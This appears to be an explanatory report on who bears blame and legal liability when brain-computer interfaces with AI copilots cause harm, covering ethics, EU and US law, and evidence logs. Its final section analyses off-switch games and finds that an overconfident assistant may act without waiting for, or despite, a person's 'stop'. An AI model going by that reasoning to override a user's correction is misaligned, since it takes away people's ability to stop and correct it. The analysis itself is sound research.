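Even when Nina is at fault, Rainey and colleagues would blame her less than Rick. They borrow the idea of a "reasonable adjustment" from British employment law, which requires employers to accommodate disabled workers, and apply it to how people judge accidents. They compare it to making allowances for someone with limited mobility who walks slowly in a rushing crowd. The allowance does not cover crimes that a user intends. Somebody may also still owe the bystander help or compensation, because Nina's chair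 hurts the bystander as badly as Rick's does.

In their reply, *BCI-Mediated Action, Blame, and Responsibility*, Vukov and Rempala (2020) suggest starting with how much blame would be proportionate and working back to responsibility. They say that need, training, luck and remorse affect blame. This approach has a practical advantage, since it is easier to find out whether Nina completed her training than to measure how much control she had at a given moment.

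But some of these factors are poor guides to responsibility. If Nina sprains a stranger's ankle, Vukov and Rempala say that people may blame her more when the stranger turns out to be a professional runner with a race the next day. Yet she had no more control over the chair and no more reason to expect an accident. Her remorse may be a good reason to forgive her, but it doesn't change what she could have foreseen.

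### Was the decoder right?

Rathkopf (2024), in *Culpability, control, and brain-computer interfaces*, argues that in cases like Bob's punch, it is confused to insist on knowing whether the BCI decoded the user's intention correctly before judging whether the user is culpable. He thinks that, at least for moral culpability, we should understand BCI actions as we understand actions people perform with ordinary, if complex, tools.

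Two examples support separating the question of whether the decoder was right from the question of whether the user is to blame. A man might command his brain-controlled arm to hand a visitor a cup, without knowing that someone has just filled it with boiling water. The decoder is right, and he is blameless. On another day, he might know that the arm keeps veering left and still use it to carry tea past a child. If the arm veers again, he is to blame even though the decoder is wrong. In both cases, we can judge his responsibility by what he intended, knew and risked, without deciding whether the decoder was right.

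Decoding errors can still excuse a user. A muscle spasm would excuse Sam, and a misread signal could likewise excuse Bob if he had taken proper care. Investigators would then check whether the decoder had failed, just as they would check whether a driver's brakes had failed. This fits the comparison with tools, as long as decoding accuracy is treated as one piece of evidence and not as a test that every case must pass first.

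Grübler (2011), in *Beyond the responsibility gap*, rejects the gap argument, arguing that people can be responsible for an event without causally controlling every detail. Someone who pours tea, for example, is responsible for pouring it even though they don't control how each drop moves. This argument works well for a copilot that adjusts the fingers around a mug the user has chosen. It is less persuasive when the copilot picks the mug and the user wanted the pill box, because the choice of object is more than a detail of the action.

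### Dividing responsibility among people

The gap argument is about the moment when the tea spills, but users, engineers and clinicians all made decisions before then. Each can be responsible for those decisions even if none of them controlled the whole event.

| | What they could control | What they could foresee | What might make them blameworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The man | Whether to use the arm with a visitor in reach | That it sometimes fetches the wrong object | He ignored a warning, or could have stopped the arm and didn't |
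| The engineers | The prior, the arbitration rule and the limits on what the arm may do | That a strong prior will sometimes outweigh a correct command | They didn't test for this, or let the arm lift hot drinks on weak evidence |
| The clinicians | His training and their advice on using the arm at home | That his control is worse on some days | They didn't tell him about a failure they knew of |

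Several of these people may be partly to blame, and sometimes none of them will be, just as a careful driver in a well-maintained car can injure someone without anybody being at fault. But a company should not be able to escape blame by making its software harder to predict, because it controls that choice and the risks are foreseeable.

Wolkenstein and colleagues look for remedies in the ethics of algorithms, a field that studies systems such as credit scoring. They note that a bank uses an algorithm to judge someone else, who can complain to the bank, whereas a BCI user is usually also the person who has to live with the algorithm's mistakes. Those mistakes can still harm other people, for example if a BCI-controlled wheelchair hits a bystander.

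They see promise in auditing, in which researchers or regulators test how reliably a BCI works without having to understand its inner workings. They are more cautious about software that explains each decision afterwards, since repeated explanations might make users trust it too much. They also want designers to keep some responsibility for testing their algorithms, and they suggest comparing the user to the owner of a domestic animal. An owner can't always predict what a dog will do but is still responsible for it, to a degree that depends partly on what the owner knew and how careful the owner was.

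These proposals identify who could share responsibility, but not how much each person should bear. Burwell, Sample and Racine (2017), in *Ethical aspects of brain computer interfaces*, found a similar lack of detail across 42 articles, which listed many ethical problems but made few concrete recommendations.

Wolkenstein and colleagues also propose that users should have a right to veto actions with an emergency stop. Rainey and colleagues are doubtful about vetoes for robotic limbs, because checking each movement before it happens would tire users and slow them down. That objection doesn't apply to a stop button, but the button makes the man more responsible only if he can use it before the tea spills.

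### An unwanted image and an abandoned plan

In *Two Problems of Moral Luck for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Miller tests these ideas with imaginary BCIs that are somewhat more advanced than real ones. Saul is sitting in a dull meeting with a glass of water when he involuntarily starts to imagine throwing it in a colleague's face. Nothing happens. Paul has the same experience, but he controls his prosthetic arms through a BCI. The BCI wrongly decodes the imagined throw as a command, and his arm throws the water.

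Miller thinks Paul is not to blame. Paul didn't choose to imagine throwing the water, and if he isn't to blame for the image, he isn't to blame for what it caused.

Suppose that Terry is standing on a skyscraper with his business rival, Gary. He forms a plan to push Gary off at a later date if their dealings go badly, but moments later he abandons it out of conscience. Barry, in the same position, forms the same plan and would also have abandoned it, but his BCI misreads his intention to act later as an intention to act now, and his prosthetic arms push Gary to his death. Barry had learned that BCIs can make this mistake, though he wasn't thinking about it at the time.

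Paul's excuse doesn't work for Barry, who formed his plan voluntarily and was wrong to do so. Barry also had enough information to foresee the danger. A man died, so Barry seems more to blame than Terry. Yet the only difference between them is a device error that Barry didn't control.

Philosophers call it moral luck when something outside a person's control affects how much blame the person deserves. In a standard example, two drivers swerve recklessly onto the pavement, and only one hits a pedestrian. Many people would blame that driver more. Miller is concerned that people who depend on BCIs would face an extra source of bad luck, though he doesn't dispute this common judgment. A driver with BCI-controlled arms is exposed to failures of the arms as well as the car.

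Miller raises the same problem about punishment. He considers four ways out:

| Possible solution | Miller's response |
|---|---|
| Barry had more control than Terry, because he knew about the risk and could have avoided forming the plan | It is unreasonable to expect this of him |
| Terry and Barry both deserve punishment | Terry took no step towards carrying out his plan |
| Barry is to blame for the death but doesn't deserve punishment for it | Anyone to blame for something so serious would deserve punishment |
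| Barry is not to blame for the death | Miller defends this solution |

Miller's defence of Barry depends on the difference between what someone could foresee and what they could reasonably be expected to foresee. People can fairly be blamed for an outcome only if they could reasonably have been expected to foresee and avoid it. Barry could have foreseen Gary's death only by checking each of his own plans, however fleeting, in case the BCI misread it. Miller argues that this would take extraordinary powers of attention, or else force BCI users to live in "perpetual slow motion". He cites focus groups on a BCI for spelling, in which participants worried about mental fatigue and said that even the noise of an ice maker could break their concentration.

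Miller uses more ordinary cases to argue that Barry would need to watch for more than murderous plans. Carrie is about to file a fraudulent tax return when her phone interrupts her, so she plans to submit it after replying to a message. The BCI makes her hand submit it at once, before her guilt can return and change her mind. Sherry plans to test her new car's acceleration after lunch, but her prosthetic leg presses the pedal immediately. If BCI users had to watch for every plan that might do harm, they would have to watch for a great many.

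That shows that a general duty to monitor one's plans would be too demanding, but a narrow duty might not be, since most people rarely plan a murder. Miller acknowledges in a note that one could blame Barry and still excuse Carrie and Sherry. The better objection to the narrow duty is that Barry can't inspect a plan before he has formed it, and by then his arms may already be moving. It is more realistic to expect him to step back from the edge, or switch off his arms, when he notices that he is getting angry. Miller doubts that anyone could neatly list the situations BCI users should avoid, but people take sensible precautions without such a list.

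Existing motor implants don't detect plans to commit a murder next month, but a system such as NI-ACT could carry out a reach that the user prepared and then decided against. Preparing to pick up a cup isn't wrong, so the case for blaming the user would be much weaker than the case for blaming Barry.

Barry can't dismiss Gary's death just because he is blameless. Miller draws on the philosopher Bernard Williams, who described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Because he was driving, he will feel something that a bystander doesn't, which Williams called agent-regret. Barry could express it to Gary's family, who might reasonably refuse to see him. Miller is less sure that Barry should apologise in a way that accepts fault for the death, though Barry could certainly apologise for the plan.

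### Is a BCI with a copilot still a tool?

Clausen et al. (2017) note that adding autonomous components to a BCI-controlled device turns its use into shared control, even though the device may seem like just another tool. An ordinary tool, such as a hammer, doesn't choose what it acts on. Rainey and colleagues imagine a car that does everything except steer, and they question whether the person steering is really driving. They suggest that someone with a smart prosthesis may be more like an employer giving tasks to an employee.

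Autonomy may matter less than whether the user can predict what the software will do. UCLA's robotic arm picked up the first block it came close to. This rule takes a decision away from the user, but he can learn it and keep the arm clear of blocks he doesn't want. A copilot whose choice depends on a camera, past habits and a learned model is much harder to predict. If it lifts a mug because the user usually drinks tea at four o'clock, and nobody has told him that the time of day affects what it does, he has had no chance to learn how it works.

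The comparison also assumes that a person can put down a faulty tool. Wolkenstein and colleagues point out that a bank can decide on a loan without an algorithm, but a BCI is part of the user's action and "not merely a replaceable instrument". A man who can't move without the device can't simply wait for engineers to improve it. This dependence strengthens the case for making allowances for Nina and puts more of the responsibility on the people who can improve her chair.

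A decoder that keeps changing also makes it harder to hold the user responsible, because the user gains control and foresight through training. If a mechanic altered a car's steering overnight without telling the owner, the fact that the owner had taken driving lessons would be a poor reason to blame the owner for a crash the next morning. An update to the decoder can likewise make the user's training unreliable. Responsibility then shifts towards whoever approved the update, and an audit of last month's decoder no longer shows that this month's is reliable.

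Sometimes the user has helped change the decoder. If the man in Card and colleagues' study carelessly confirms "I can come on Friday" when he meant "can't", he helps train the system to repeat the mistake. He is then more like a pet owner than someone using a tool, since owners influence how their animals behave without fully controlling it. But the researchers decided how the software would learn from him and how to test each update, and he could not have known which later sentence it would get wrong as a result.

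### What the public, researchers and users think

*Thoughts Unlocked by Technology* (Schmid, Friedrich and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 1,000 people in Germany aged 18 to 65 in the summer of 2018. Respondents first watched a two-minute video in which a paralysed person controlled a robotic arm and a woman flew a drone. Of the respondents, 76.1% agreed that the user is responsible for BCI actions, while 5.8% disagreed, and 69.1% agreed that such an action is still a human action.

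These answers give little guidance on the spilled tea. The statement about responsibility didn't mention accidents, decoding errors or a copilot, and the survey concentrated on BCIs that people control deliberately. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had ever tried one. Schmid and colleagues also acknowledge that the video, which showed BCIs fairly positively, may have influenced opinions. The respondents did see a need for precautions, with 56.3% favouring legal regulation and 44.6% favouring a licence for users.

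*The Asilomar Survey* (Nijboer, Clausen and colleagues, 2011) questioned 145 BCI researchers at a 2010 conference in California. Of these, 73% wanted all BCI teams to follow a common code on team responsibility. Sixty percent agreed that a team should stick to one analysis of the risks and benefits, but 41% thought it acceptable for a patient to hear team members disagree. A patient who hears only the agreed analysis may not learn about a risk that worries one of the engineers, and would then be less able to foresee an accident.

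Only about 20% of the researchers thought that a device counts as a BCI only if it lets the user choose to send each signal. Most of them therefore accepted as BCIs some devices that can act without a deliberate command. The German respondents' confidence in the user's responsibility would be hardest to justify for these devices.

People who have used BCIs seem less willing than the public to accept responsibility. Schmid and colleagues say, based on their earlier interviews with healthy users, that users tend to deny it, at least for unsuccessful or harmful actions. The illusion of control that Kögel and colleagues suggested may explain this, but users may also know from experience how often a device goes wrong. Researchers could investigate this by describing several versions of the same accident to users and non-users, varying whether the person or the copilot chose the mug, whether the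 person needed the arm, and whether the decoder had changed overnight.

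## How does the law divide liability among user, maker and clinician?

The visitor with the scalded hand could report the man to the police, sue for compensation, or both. His claim that he never meant the arm to touch the mug might clear him of a crime, but it may not settle who pays for her treatment. Criminal courts usually require fault, while civil courts sometimes make a company pay without it. There seems to be no published ruling or lawsuit over a BCI-controlled arm injuring a bystander, so lawyers have to reason from general rules and imagined cases.

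### Did the man act?

Most crimes require both a voluntary act and a guilty mind. Weinberger and Greenbaum's *Are BMI Prosthetics Uncontrollable Frankensteinian Monsters?* uses the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes's classic definition of an act as a willed contraction of a muscle. A paralysed man who moves a robotic arm contracts no muscle, so on a literal reading he could punch someone on purpose without having acted.

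Rainey and colleagues want lawmakers to broaden the definition of action as "willed bodily movement" to include actions through a BCI. Courts might reach the same result without new legislation. The requirement excuses people whose bodies move without their choosing it, as in a seizure, whereas someone who deliberately throws a punch with a robotic arm has chosen to act.

The definition matters outside criminal trials too. *Brain–Computer Interfaces, Completely Locked-In State in Neurodegenerative Diseases, and End-of-Life Decisions* (Poppe and Elger, 2023) discusses assisted suicide in Switzerland, where the person must have the capacity to decide and must physically control the taking of the drug. A pump that responds to a small movement of a finger, toe or jaw is enough, but someone who has lost all movement could only use a BCI. Poppe and Elger argue that if the law holds BCI users responsible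 for harming others, it should accept BCI control here as well. That inference is shaky because a court can find a user careless without deciding whether the decoder read him correctly, while in an assisted suicide that is the central question. Poppe and Elger are more convincing when they suggest that people with ALS train the decoder and state their wishes while they can still communicate with their eyes.

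Liability is harder to assign for the spilled tea than for the punch because the copilot chose the mug. Weinberger and Greenbaum imagine a prosthesis that has learned that its user always follows movements A and B with C. One day he wants to make movement D instead, but the software treats the unfamiliar signal as noise, or starts C before he has produced any signal for D, and the arm hits somebody. He can argue that C was not his act. He can also argue that he had no guilty mind, since the Model Penal Code, a template for US state criminal laws, requires that a person acted purposely, knowingly, recklessly or negligently.

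Weinberger and Greenbaum are also worried about implants in the posterior parietal cortex, an area that helps to plan movements. Some research suggests that people can cancel a movement their brain has begun to prepare until about 200 milliseconds before it starts. An implant that acts on an early plan might move the arm before the user has had the chance to cancel. They acknowledge that scientists dispute the findings. The worry also applies less to slower devices such as robotic arms, which usually take longer than 200 milliseconds to reach a mug, so the user may be able to stop them on the way.

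Losing control is a poor defence for someone who should have foreseen it. Weinberger and Greenbaum mention a Canadian man, Parks, whom the courts acquitted of murdering his mother-in-law because he had apparently stabbed her in his sleep. But in the English case *Kay v. Butterworth*, a driver fell asleep and drove into a column of American soldiers, and the judge held him guilty at least of driving without due care because he should have stopped when he felt drowsy. A prosecutor could likewise consider what the man with the robotic arm knew before the spill.

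In *Legal liabilities of BCI-users* (2019), Christoph Bublitz and colleagues applied general legal principles, mostly from continental Europe, to typical BCI accidents. According to a summary by INTERFACES, the research project behind the paper, they found that existing criminal and civil law can settle most cases. The user will usually be responsible, even if a computer controlled the harmful event, including one that had taught itself. Using a machine that could foreseeably behave in unpredictable ways is enough for negligence or recklessness.

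Bublitz and colleagues see much less of a responsibility gap than some philosophers do, but their standard is severe. Any decoder that learns could foreseeably do something unforeseeable, so the standard, taken literally, would make the man negligent whenever he used the arm near other people, however careful he was. They suggest reconsidering negligence for people who use a BCI to restore a lost function, which would soften the result for him.

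### What the user and the clinician owe

The visitor can win a civil claim without proving a crime. According to *Understanding the Ethical Issues of Brain-Computer Interfaces (BCIs)*, Bublitz and colleagues would hold a user liable if he does something harmful with the BCI, if he fails to prevent harm that results from it, or if the harm was a foreseeable outcome of using it.

*Applying the Brain-Computer Interface Discourse to Negligence* proposes that courts use research on BCI control to decide which risks a user could reasonably foresee and what precautions he could take. Some precautions are easy, such as putting a lid on a mug of tea. The user's practice results from that day would also be useful evidence. A man who scored 60% in practice and served tea later that morning has a weaker defense than one whose decoder had worked well for months.

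Bublitz and colleagues think the right standard for such civil claims is strict liability, under which a person pays even if they took every precaution. Burwell and colleagues found that some ethicists would instead treat an unintended movement as a flaw in the device. Strict liability for the user gives the visitor somebody to sue, but the user may have no money and is the person least able to fix the decoder. Compulsory insurance, as for cars, would deal with much of this, but disabled people would have to pay premiums to use their arms unless the state paid instead.

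*Emergent Neurotechnologies and Challenges to Responsibility Frameworks* discusses whether claims against the neurosurgeon who implanted a device and the neurologist who set its parameters belong under medical malpractice, product liability or something more direct. Malpractice seems the natural fit if a clinician chose an unsuitable patient, trained him badly or didn't disclose a known fault. But a clinician's duties are mainly to the patient, and legal systems differ on when a stranger whom the patient hurts can rely on those duties. The visitor may therefore find it easier to sue the company that made the arm.

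### The maker's liability in Europe

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products and repealing Council Directive 85/374/EEC* (2024), usually called the revised Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers compensate people injured by a defective product, including bystanders, even if the manufacturer was not careless. Software counts as a product, including AI systems and cloud-based programs, so the visitor could sue both the company that supplied the copilot and the one that built the arm. If both are liable, she can claim the full compensation from either.

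A product is defective if it is less safe than the public is entitled to expect, or than the law requires. One wrong grasp doesn't prove a defect, since no decoder is perfect. But the court must consider the needs of the intended users and the product's ability to learn after sale. Under the directive's preamble, foreseeable use can include lapses of concentration, which matters a good deal for a device that works only while its user concentrates. An unsafe arm is still defective even if the manual lists every possible mishap.

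Under the older directive, a manufacturer could avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after it had put the product on the market. The new directive removes this defence if the defect comes from software the manufacturer still controls, including an update or the lack of an update needed for safety. The preamble also mentions machine-learning algorithms. If an overnight recalibration makes the arm veer left, the manufacturer can't avoid liability by showing that the arm worked properly when it left the factory.

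The law treats a device as a new product after a "substantial modification", whether the change comes from an update or from an AI system's continuous learning. Where product safety rules set no threshold, the change must alter the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee, and must create or increase a hazard. Routine recalibration would probably not qualify, because the manufacturer planned for it. Adding a new copilot that chooses objects by itself might qualify, and a hospital that installed one without the manufacturer's agreement could become liable as a manufacturer.

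The visitor still has to prove the defect, her injury and the link between them. But once she has shown that her claim is plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the manufacturer does not comply. The court also presumes a defect if the arm did not meet a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury, or if it obviously malfunctioned, like a glass bottle that explodes in normal use. That last presumption may not help her, because an arm that lifts a mug has obviously malfunctioned only if the man commanded something else, which the parties dispute.

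Another presumption suits her better. If the case is so complex that she faces "excessive difficulties" in proving it, she need only show that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely. The preamble lists innovative medical devices and machine learning as examples of complexity, and does not require her to explain how the AI works. The manufacturer can rebut each of these presumptions.

The effect of the user's carelessness depends on who was hurt. Suppose the man had ignored a warning that morning, and the arm was also defective. The manufacturer would still owe the visitor the full amount, though national law may let it recover some of the money from the man. If the tea had scalded the man himself, a court could reduce his compensation or refuse it, because an injured person's own fault counts against their claim.

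The directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost personal data, but not every harm a BCI can cause. *Brain Computer Interfaces and Communication Disabilities* lists defamation and threats among the wrongs for which the user of a speech BCI might be responsible. If the man loses a contract because of the sentence "I can come on Friday", his loss is purely financial, and the directive excludes it. If a device speaks a thought he meant to keep private, it infringes his privacy, but that alone gives him no claim under the directive. In either case, he would need to rely on a contract or another branch of national law. The directive also excludes products that nobody supplies commercially, so it may not cover a university's experimental arm.

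### An uneven start across the EU

The new rules apply to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, so an arm already on sale by then generally stays under the old ones. Member states must write the directive into their own law by 9 December, and many are behind. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm alert, reports that with less than four months left, Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, twelve countries had draft laws, seven had taken first steps, and five had made no known public progress.

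Germany has since caught up, with the Bundestag passing its law in October, according to *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), a press release from the governing coalition. In Sweden, a parliamentary committee backed a new law in November, with a proposed start date of 1 January 2027, according to Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026). Austria still had no government bill before parliament on 4 December, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026).

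If a country is late in putting the directive into national law, the visitor could be without her new rights for a time. Directives bind governments, and a person generally cannot enforce one against a private company until it is part of national law. In the meantime, she would have to use the old product liability law, which judges would interpret in line with the directive as far as they could, or try to claim against the state for the delay.

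National laws will still differ somewhat once all of them are in force. Reed Smith notes that Finland will not let manufacturers escape liability by proving that science could not have revealed the defect at the time, whereas Germany generally will. The draft laws in Finland and Sweden also use less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties", which could make it easier for claimants there to use that presumption. Courts may have to decide whether the directive allows this wording. EU lawmakers also have not agreed whether to add separate liability rules for AI. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reported a split over bringing such rules back in October.

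### The maker's liability in the United States

An American visitor might have no claim against the manufacturer. ACSH's *My Subconscious Made Me Do It* explains that a company that followed Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requirements generally can't be sued in a way that would conflict with them. Lawyers call this preemption, because federal law displaces state law.

A manufacturer's liability under state law depends largely on how the device reached the market. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court blocked state-law claims over a heart catheter that had gone through premarket approval, the FDA's most demanding review. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), it had let claims proceed over a pacemaker lead that the FDA had cleared because it was similar to older devices. A claim can still survive premarket approval if the manufacturer broke a federal rule and state law imposes the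 same duty, for example if it built a brain-controlled arm differently from the approved design.

An implant and the arm it controls may go through different reviews. The visitor might then be able to sue the arm's maker but not the implant's, even if the decoder caused the accident. Preemption does not protect the man or his clinicians, so it may lead her to sue the people with the least influence over the software. In the EU, approval does not protect the manufacturer in this way. Complying with the law excuses the manufacturer only if the legal requirement itself caused the defect.

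### What regulators require beforehand

The FDA's 2021 guidance on implanted BCIs for people with paralysis or amputation advises developers on laboratory tests, animal tests and clinical trials. It is not binding, leaves liability to the courts, and does not require anyone to record a copilot's decisions separately from the user's commands. US law also lets a manufacturer get planned software changes authorised in advance, so that a decoder can change within agreed limits without a new review each time. Somebody still has to tell the user that his arm may behave differently after an update.

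The EU's AI Act comes closer to addressing shared control. It treats AI in a medical device as high-risk if an outside body must assess the device, as is the case for an implant. Such a system must record events automatically, let a person oversee and stop it, and come with a statement of its accuracy. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties for AI in products such as medical devices to 2 August 2028.

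Even then, the duties will be hard to apply to a BCI. The user of a robotic arm is the obvious person to oversee it, but if he cannot move at all, his command to stop passes through the same decoder that misread his signals. A stated accuracy figure might describe the decoder alone or the decoder with its copilot, and the two can differ greatly. The Act requires logs that make a system's operation traceable, but it does not specifically require a BCI to store the decoded command alongside the copilot's decision.

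The postponement also affects the visitor's lawsuit. The preamble to the Product Liability Directive says a court should presume a product is defective if it lacks logging that the law requires. Until the AI Act's logging duty applies, she can't invoke this presumption over missing logs unless another law requires logging. A manufacturer that records nothing also has little to disclose, so for now a company might be safer in court with fewer records.

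UNESCO's member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology in November 2025, which is also not binding. It recommends that governments protect mental privacy and freedom of thought, and it treats neural data as sensitive. It does not set out how a court should divide the cost of the scald between user and manufacturer, and protecting mental privacy is a reason to keep fewer of the records that would help the court decide.

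### Which records would show who moved the arm?

Bergeron, Iorio-Morin and colleagues (2023) note in *Use of Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces in Pediatric Neurosurgery* that when a robotic arm injures someone, it may be difficult to tell whether the user intended the harm or a software error caused it. Each stage of the system could leave a record that helps narrow down the cause.

| Record | What it could show | What it would leave open |
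|---|---|---|
| Raw neural signal | Whether another decoder reads the same command | Whether the signal came from a decision or a stray thought |
| Decoded command | Where the decoder sent the arm | Whether the decoder was right |
| Copilot's goal estimates and share of control | Whether the software favoured the mug | Whether its prior was reasonable |
| Final command and arm position | Whether the arm did what the software told it to | Who or what caused the software's choice |
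| Software version and update history | Whether the decoder had recently changed | Whether the change caused this movement |

Suppose the log shows a decoded command to move right, towards the pill box, and a copilot command to move left, towards the mug, and the copilot's command had enough weight to send the arm left. An investigator can rerun the calculation with the copilot's share set to zero. The arm would then go right, which shows that it went left at that instant because of the copilot.

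The rerun becomes less reliable the longer it runs. If the arm had gone right, the man would have seen something different and sent different commands, which nobody can recover from the log. After a second or two, the investigator is comparing the real accident with a rerun whose commands were responses to the real arm's movement. The first disagreement between the two commands is therefore better evidence than the end of the reach. The question is simpler in a design where the copilot takes over completely at a recorded moment.

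If the decoded command also pointed at the mug, the log would support the manufacturer, but the decoder could still have misread him. His neural response to the movement might help show whether it did. A court might initially think there was a 50% chance that the arm had moved against his intention. If it had a detector that worked as well for him as the one Wallace and colleagues tested in a monkey, an alarm would raise that probability to about 85%. The absence of an alarm would lower it only to about 43%, because the detector misses most errors. A lawyer could easily misuse the absence of an alarm as proof that he intended the movement.

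The raw neural signal is the most informative record and also the most intrusive. At a typical 30,000 samples a second and two bytes per sample, 256 electrodes produce about 55 gigabytes of raw data an hour, while four decoded velocities every 20 milliseconds take up less than 2 megabytes. An expert could use the raw signal to test whether the decoder misread the man, but a better decoder might one day extract things from it that he never meant to share. Kunz and colleagues have already detected silent counting in recordings from the speech area.

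Engineers could reduce how much raw neural signal a device stores by keeping it only in a short buffer that the device overwrites, while routinely logging commands, copilot decisions and software versions. The device would save the last half-minute of signal after a collision, a press of the stop button or a request from the user. This would preserve the evidence when a harm is noticed immediately, such as a spill, but not when it is discovered later, such as a wrong message.

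Someone also has to control access to the saved recording. If the manufacturer holds it and the visitor sues, a directive of the European Parliament and Council requires the court to limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and to weigh the interests of third parties, which would include the man. If the man alone holds it, the directive leaves disclosure to national law, because he is not a party to her case against the company. He might then refuse to hand over the recording of his brain activity even though it could clear him, and the court would have to decide about the arm without it.

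## What do these systems teach about AI assistants that infer what people want?

Suppose the man with the robotic arm asks an AI assistant on his computer to "clear out the old letters". The assistant has to infer which letters he means, much as the copilot had to infer which object he wanted. In both cases, the software has only imperfect evidence of his goal, so it also relies on a prior based on what he or other people usually want, and it may act before it is certain.

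Researchers model this situation as an assistance game. A person and an assistant share a payoff that depends on what the person wants, but the assistant doesn't know at first what that is. *AssistanceZero* (2025) describes an AI assistant that helps a person build a structure in the video game Minecraft without knowing the plan. Javdani and colleagues' robot, which weighed every possible target before helping, faced a similar problem.

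### Why an assistant might let itself be stopped

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a simple assistance game to study when a robot has a reason to let a person switch it off. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the person to either let it go ahead or stop it.

Suppose the assistant is 80% sure that the man wants a certain folder of letters deleted. Deleting it is worth 10 to him if he does and −30 if he doesn't. Deleting it at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the assistant announces the deletion first and he stops it whenever it would be a mistake, the average is 0.8 × 10 = 8. Letting him stop it raises the average by 6, even though nobody has programmed the assistant to obey.

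Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person always chooses correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. Waiting helps only because the robot learns from the person's choice. If lightning were equally likely to trip the switch whatever the robot was doing, the robot would have no such reason to leave the switch working. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any belief the robot might hold and any pattern of human error.

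### When the "stop" has to be decoded

If the man answers through a BCI, the decoder will sometimes turn "stop" into "go ahead" or the reverse. Let p be the assistant's confidence that he wants the folder deleted, and q the chance that it receives his answer correctly. With the same payoffs, waiting beats acting at once when

q ÷ (1 − q) > (p × 10) ÷ ((1 − p) × 30)

The table includes a q of 86.6%, the accuracy that Chaudhary and colleagues' locked-in participant reached in practice trials.

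| Assistant's confidence | Delete at once | Wait, answer always correct | Wait, answer correct 86.6% of the time | Accuracy needed for waiting to pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2 | 8 | 6.1 | 57% |
| 95% | 8 | 9.5 | 8.0 | 86% |
| 99% | 9.6 | 9.9 | 8.5 | 97% |

When the assistant is 99% confident, it does better on average by ignoring him and acting at once. That is fine if it really is right 99% of the time. But if it is overconfident and right only 80% of the time, acting at once is worth an average of 2 rather than 9.6, while waiting would be worth 6.1. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn designers that an overconfident agent will be hard to correct and an underconfident one won't be much use.

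They also write that it would be irresponsible for a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool to offer the child a big red off switch. They add that this clearly doesn't apply to an adult with a physical disability, because the toddler's problem is limited reasoning. But in the arithmetic above, a man with perfect judgment and a poor decoder looks just like someone with poor judgment. In one respect he looks worse, because their model assumes that people err mostly when little is at stake, whereas a decoder may misread "stop" just as often when the stakes are high. This inference from their model suggests giving such a user a more reliable way to say "stop" before building software that decides when to discount his commands.

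*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) addresses a related problem, in which a robot resists correction because it can't learn enough about the goal from the person's actions. Its solution is for the person to choose, from several equally good actions, the one that points most clearly to the goal, and for the robot to interpret the action on that assumption. This identifies the goal in one step if every goal has such an action. A noisy decoder could make those actions harder to tell apart, so the method may work less well through a BCI.

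A person can also answer clearly but lack information that the assistant has. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example about deleting files. Only the user knows whether his computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows which version its code suits. All four combinations are equally likely. Running code that matches the operating system has a payoff of 3 on the old version and 5 on the new one. Old code on the new version fails harmlessly, with a payoff of −1, but new code on the old version crashes the computer, with a payoff of −5.

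If the assistant always asks "Shall I run it?", the man has to answer without knowing which code he is approving, and the average payoff is 1. If it runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average is 1.75. So the best policy is sometimes to act without asking him, even though he is perfectly rational. Garber and colleagues also show that if the assistant can tell him everything it has observed, he can safely make every decision, which would raise the average in this example to 2. They assume that answering takes the person no time or effort, which is far from true for many BCI users.

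### Robots trained on brain error signals

Some researchers have used BCIs to train robots, with people's neural responses to mistakes, called error-related potentials, as the reward. A robot that earns a reward only when it completes a task may succeed too rarely to learn. Engineers can add "dense" rewards for progress, but they have to design these by hand for each task. Kim, Shin and Lee (2025), in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, tried using error-related potentials instead.

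They trained a simulated arm to pick up a red can and carry it to a marked spot without hitting the objects around it. The brain signals came from a public set of scalp recordings of 12 people watching a real robot that sometimes behaved unexpectedly. For each person, a decoder trained on the other 11 estimated the probability p that a recording showed a response to an error. The arm received a reward of 1 − p, combined with a reward for success and penalties for collisions. Most decoders were 70% to 90% accurate, and a few did only slightly better than chance.

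Late in training, the arm succeeded 39% of the time with the error signals, 0% when it was rewarded only for success and penalised for collisions, and 54% with dense rewards. *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (Kim, 2025), a master's thesis, reports the same experiment and figures, so it adds no independent evidence.

In November, Kim, Shin and Jang (2025) varied the weight of the error signal in the arm's reward in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*. Without the signal, the arm succeeded 22% of the time, after longer training than in the July study. Success rose to 37% at a weight of 0.3 but fell to 14% at 0.5, where the arm also had the fewest collisions. The researchers think that a heavy weight amplified the noise in the signal and made the arm too cautious. In the July study, the heaviest weight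 tested, 0.7, had worked best. The weights are not directly comparable because the two papers turn the error probability into a reward in different ways. Success also varied widely from run to run.

None of the 12 people saw the simulated arm. The software replayed their old recordings, and the researchers do not describe how they matched a recording to each simulated movement. If a programmed rule classified movements as errors and the software then played a suitable recording, the reward was that rule's output with noise added. The experiments would then show that a robot can learn from a fairly unreliable reward, but not that people's error signals reflect what they want.

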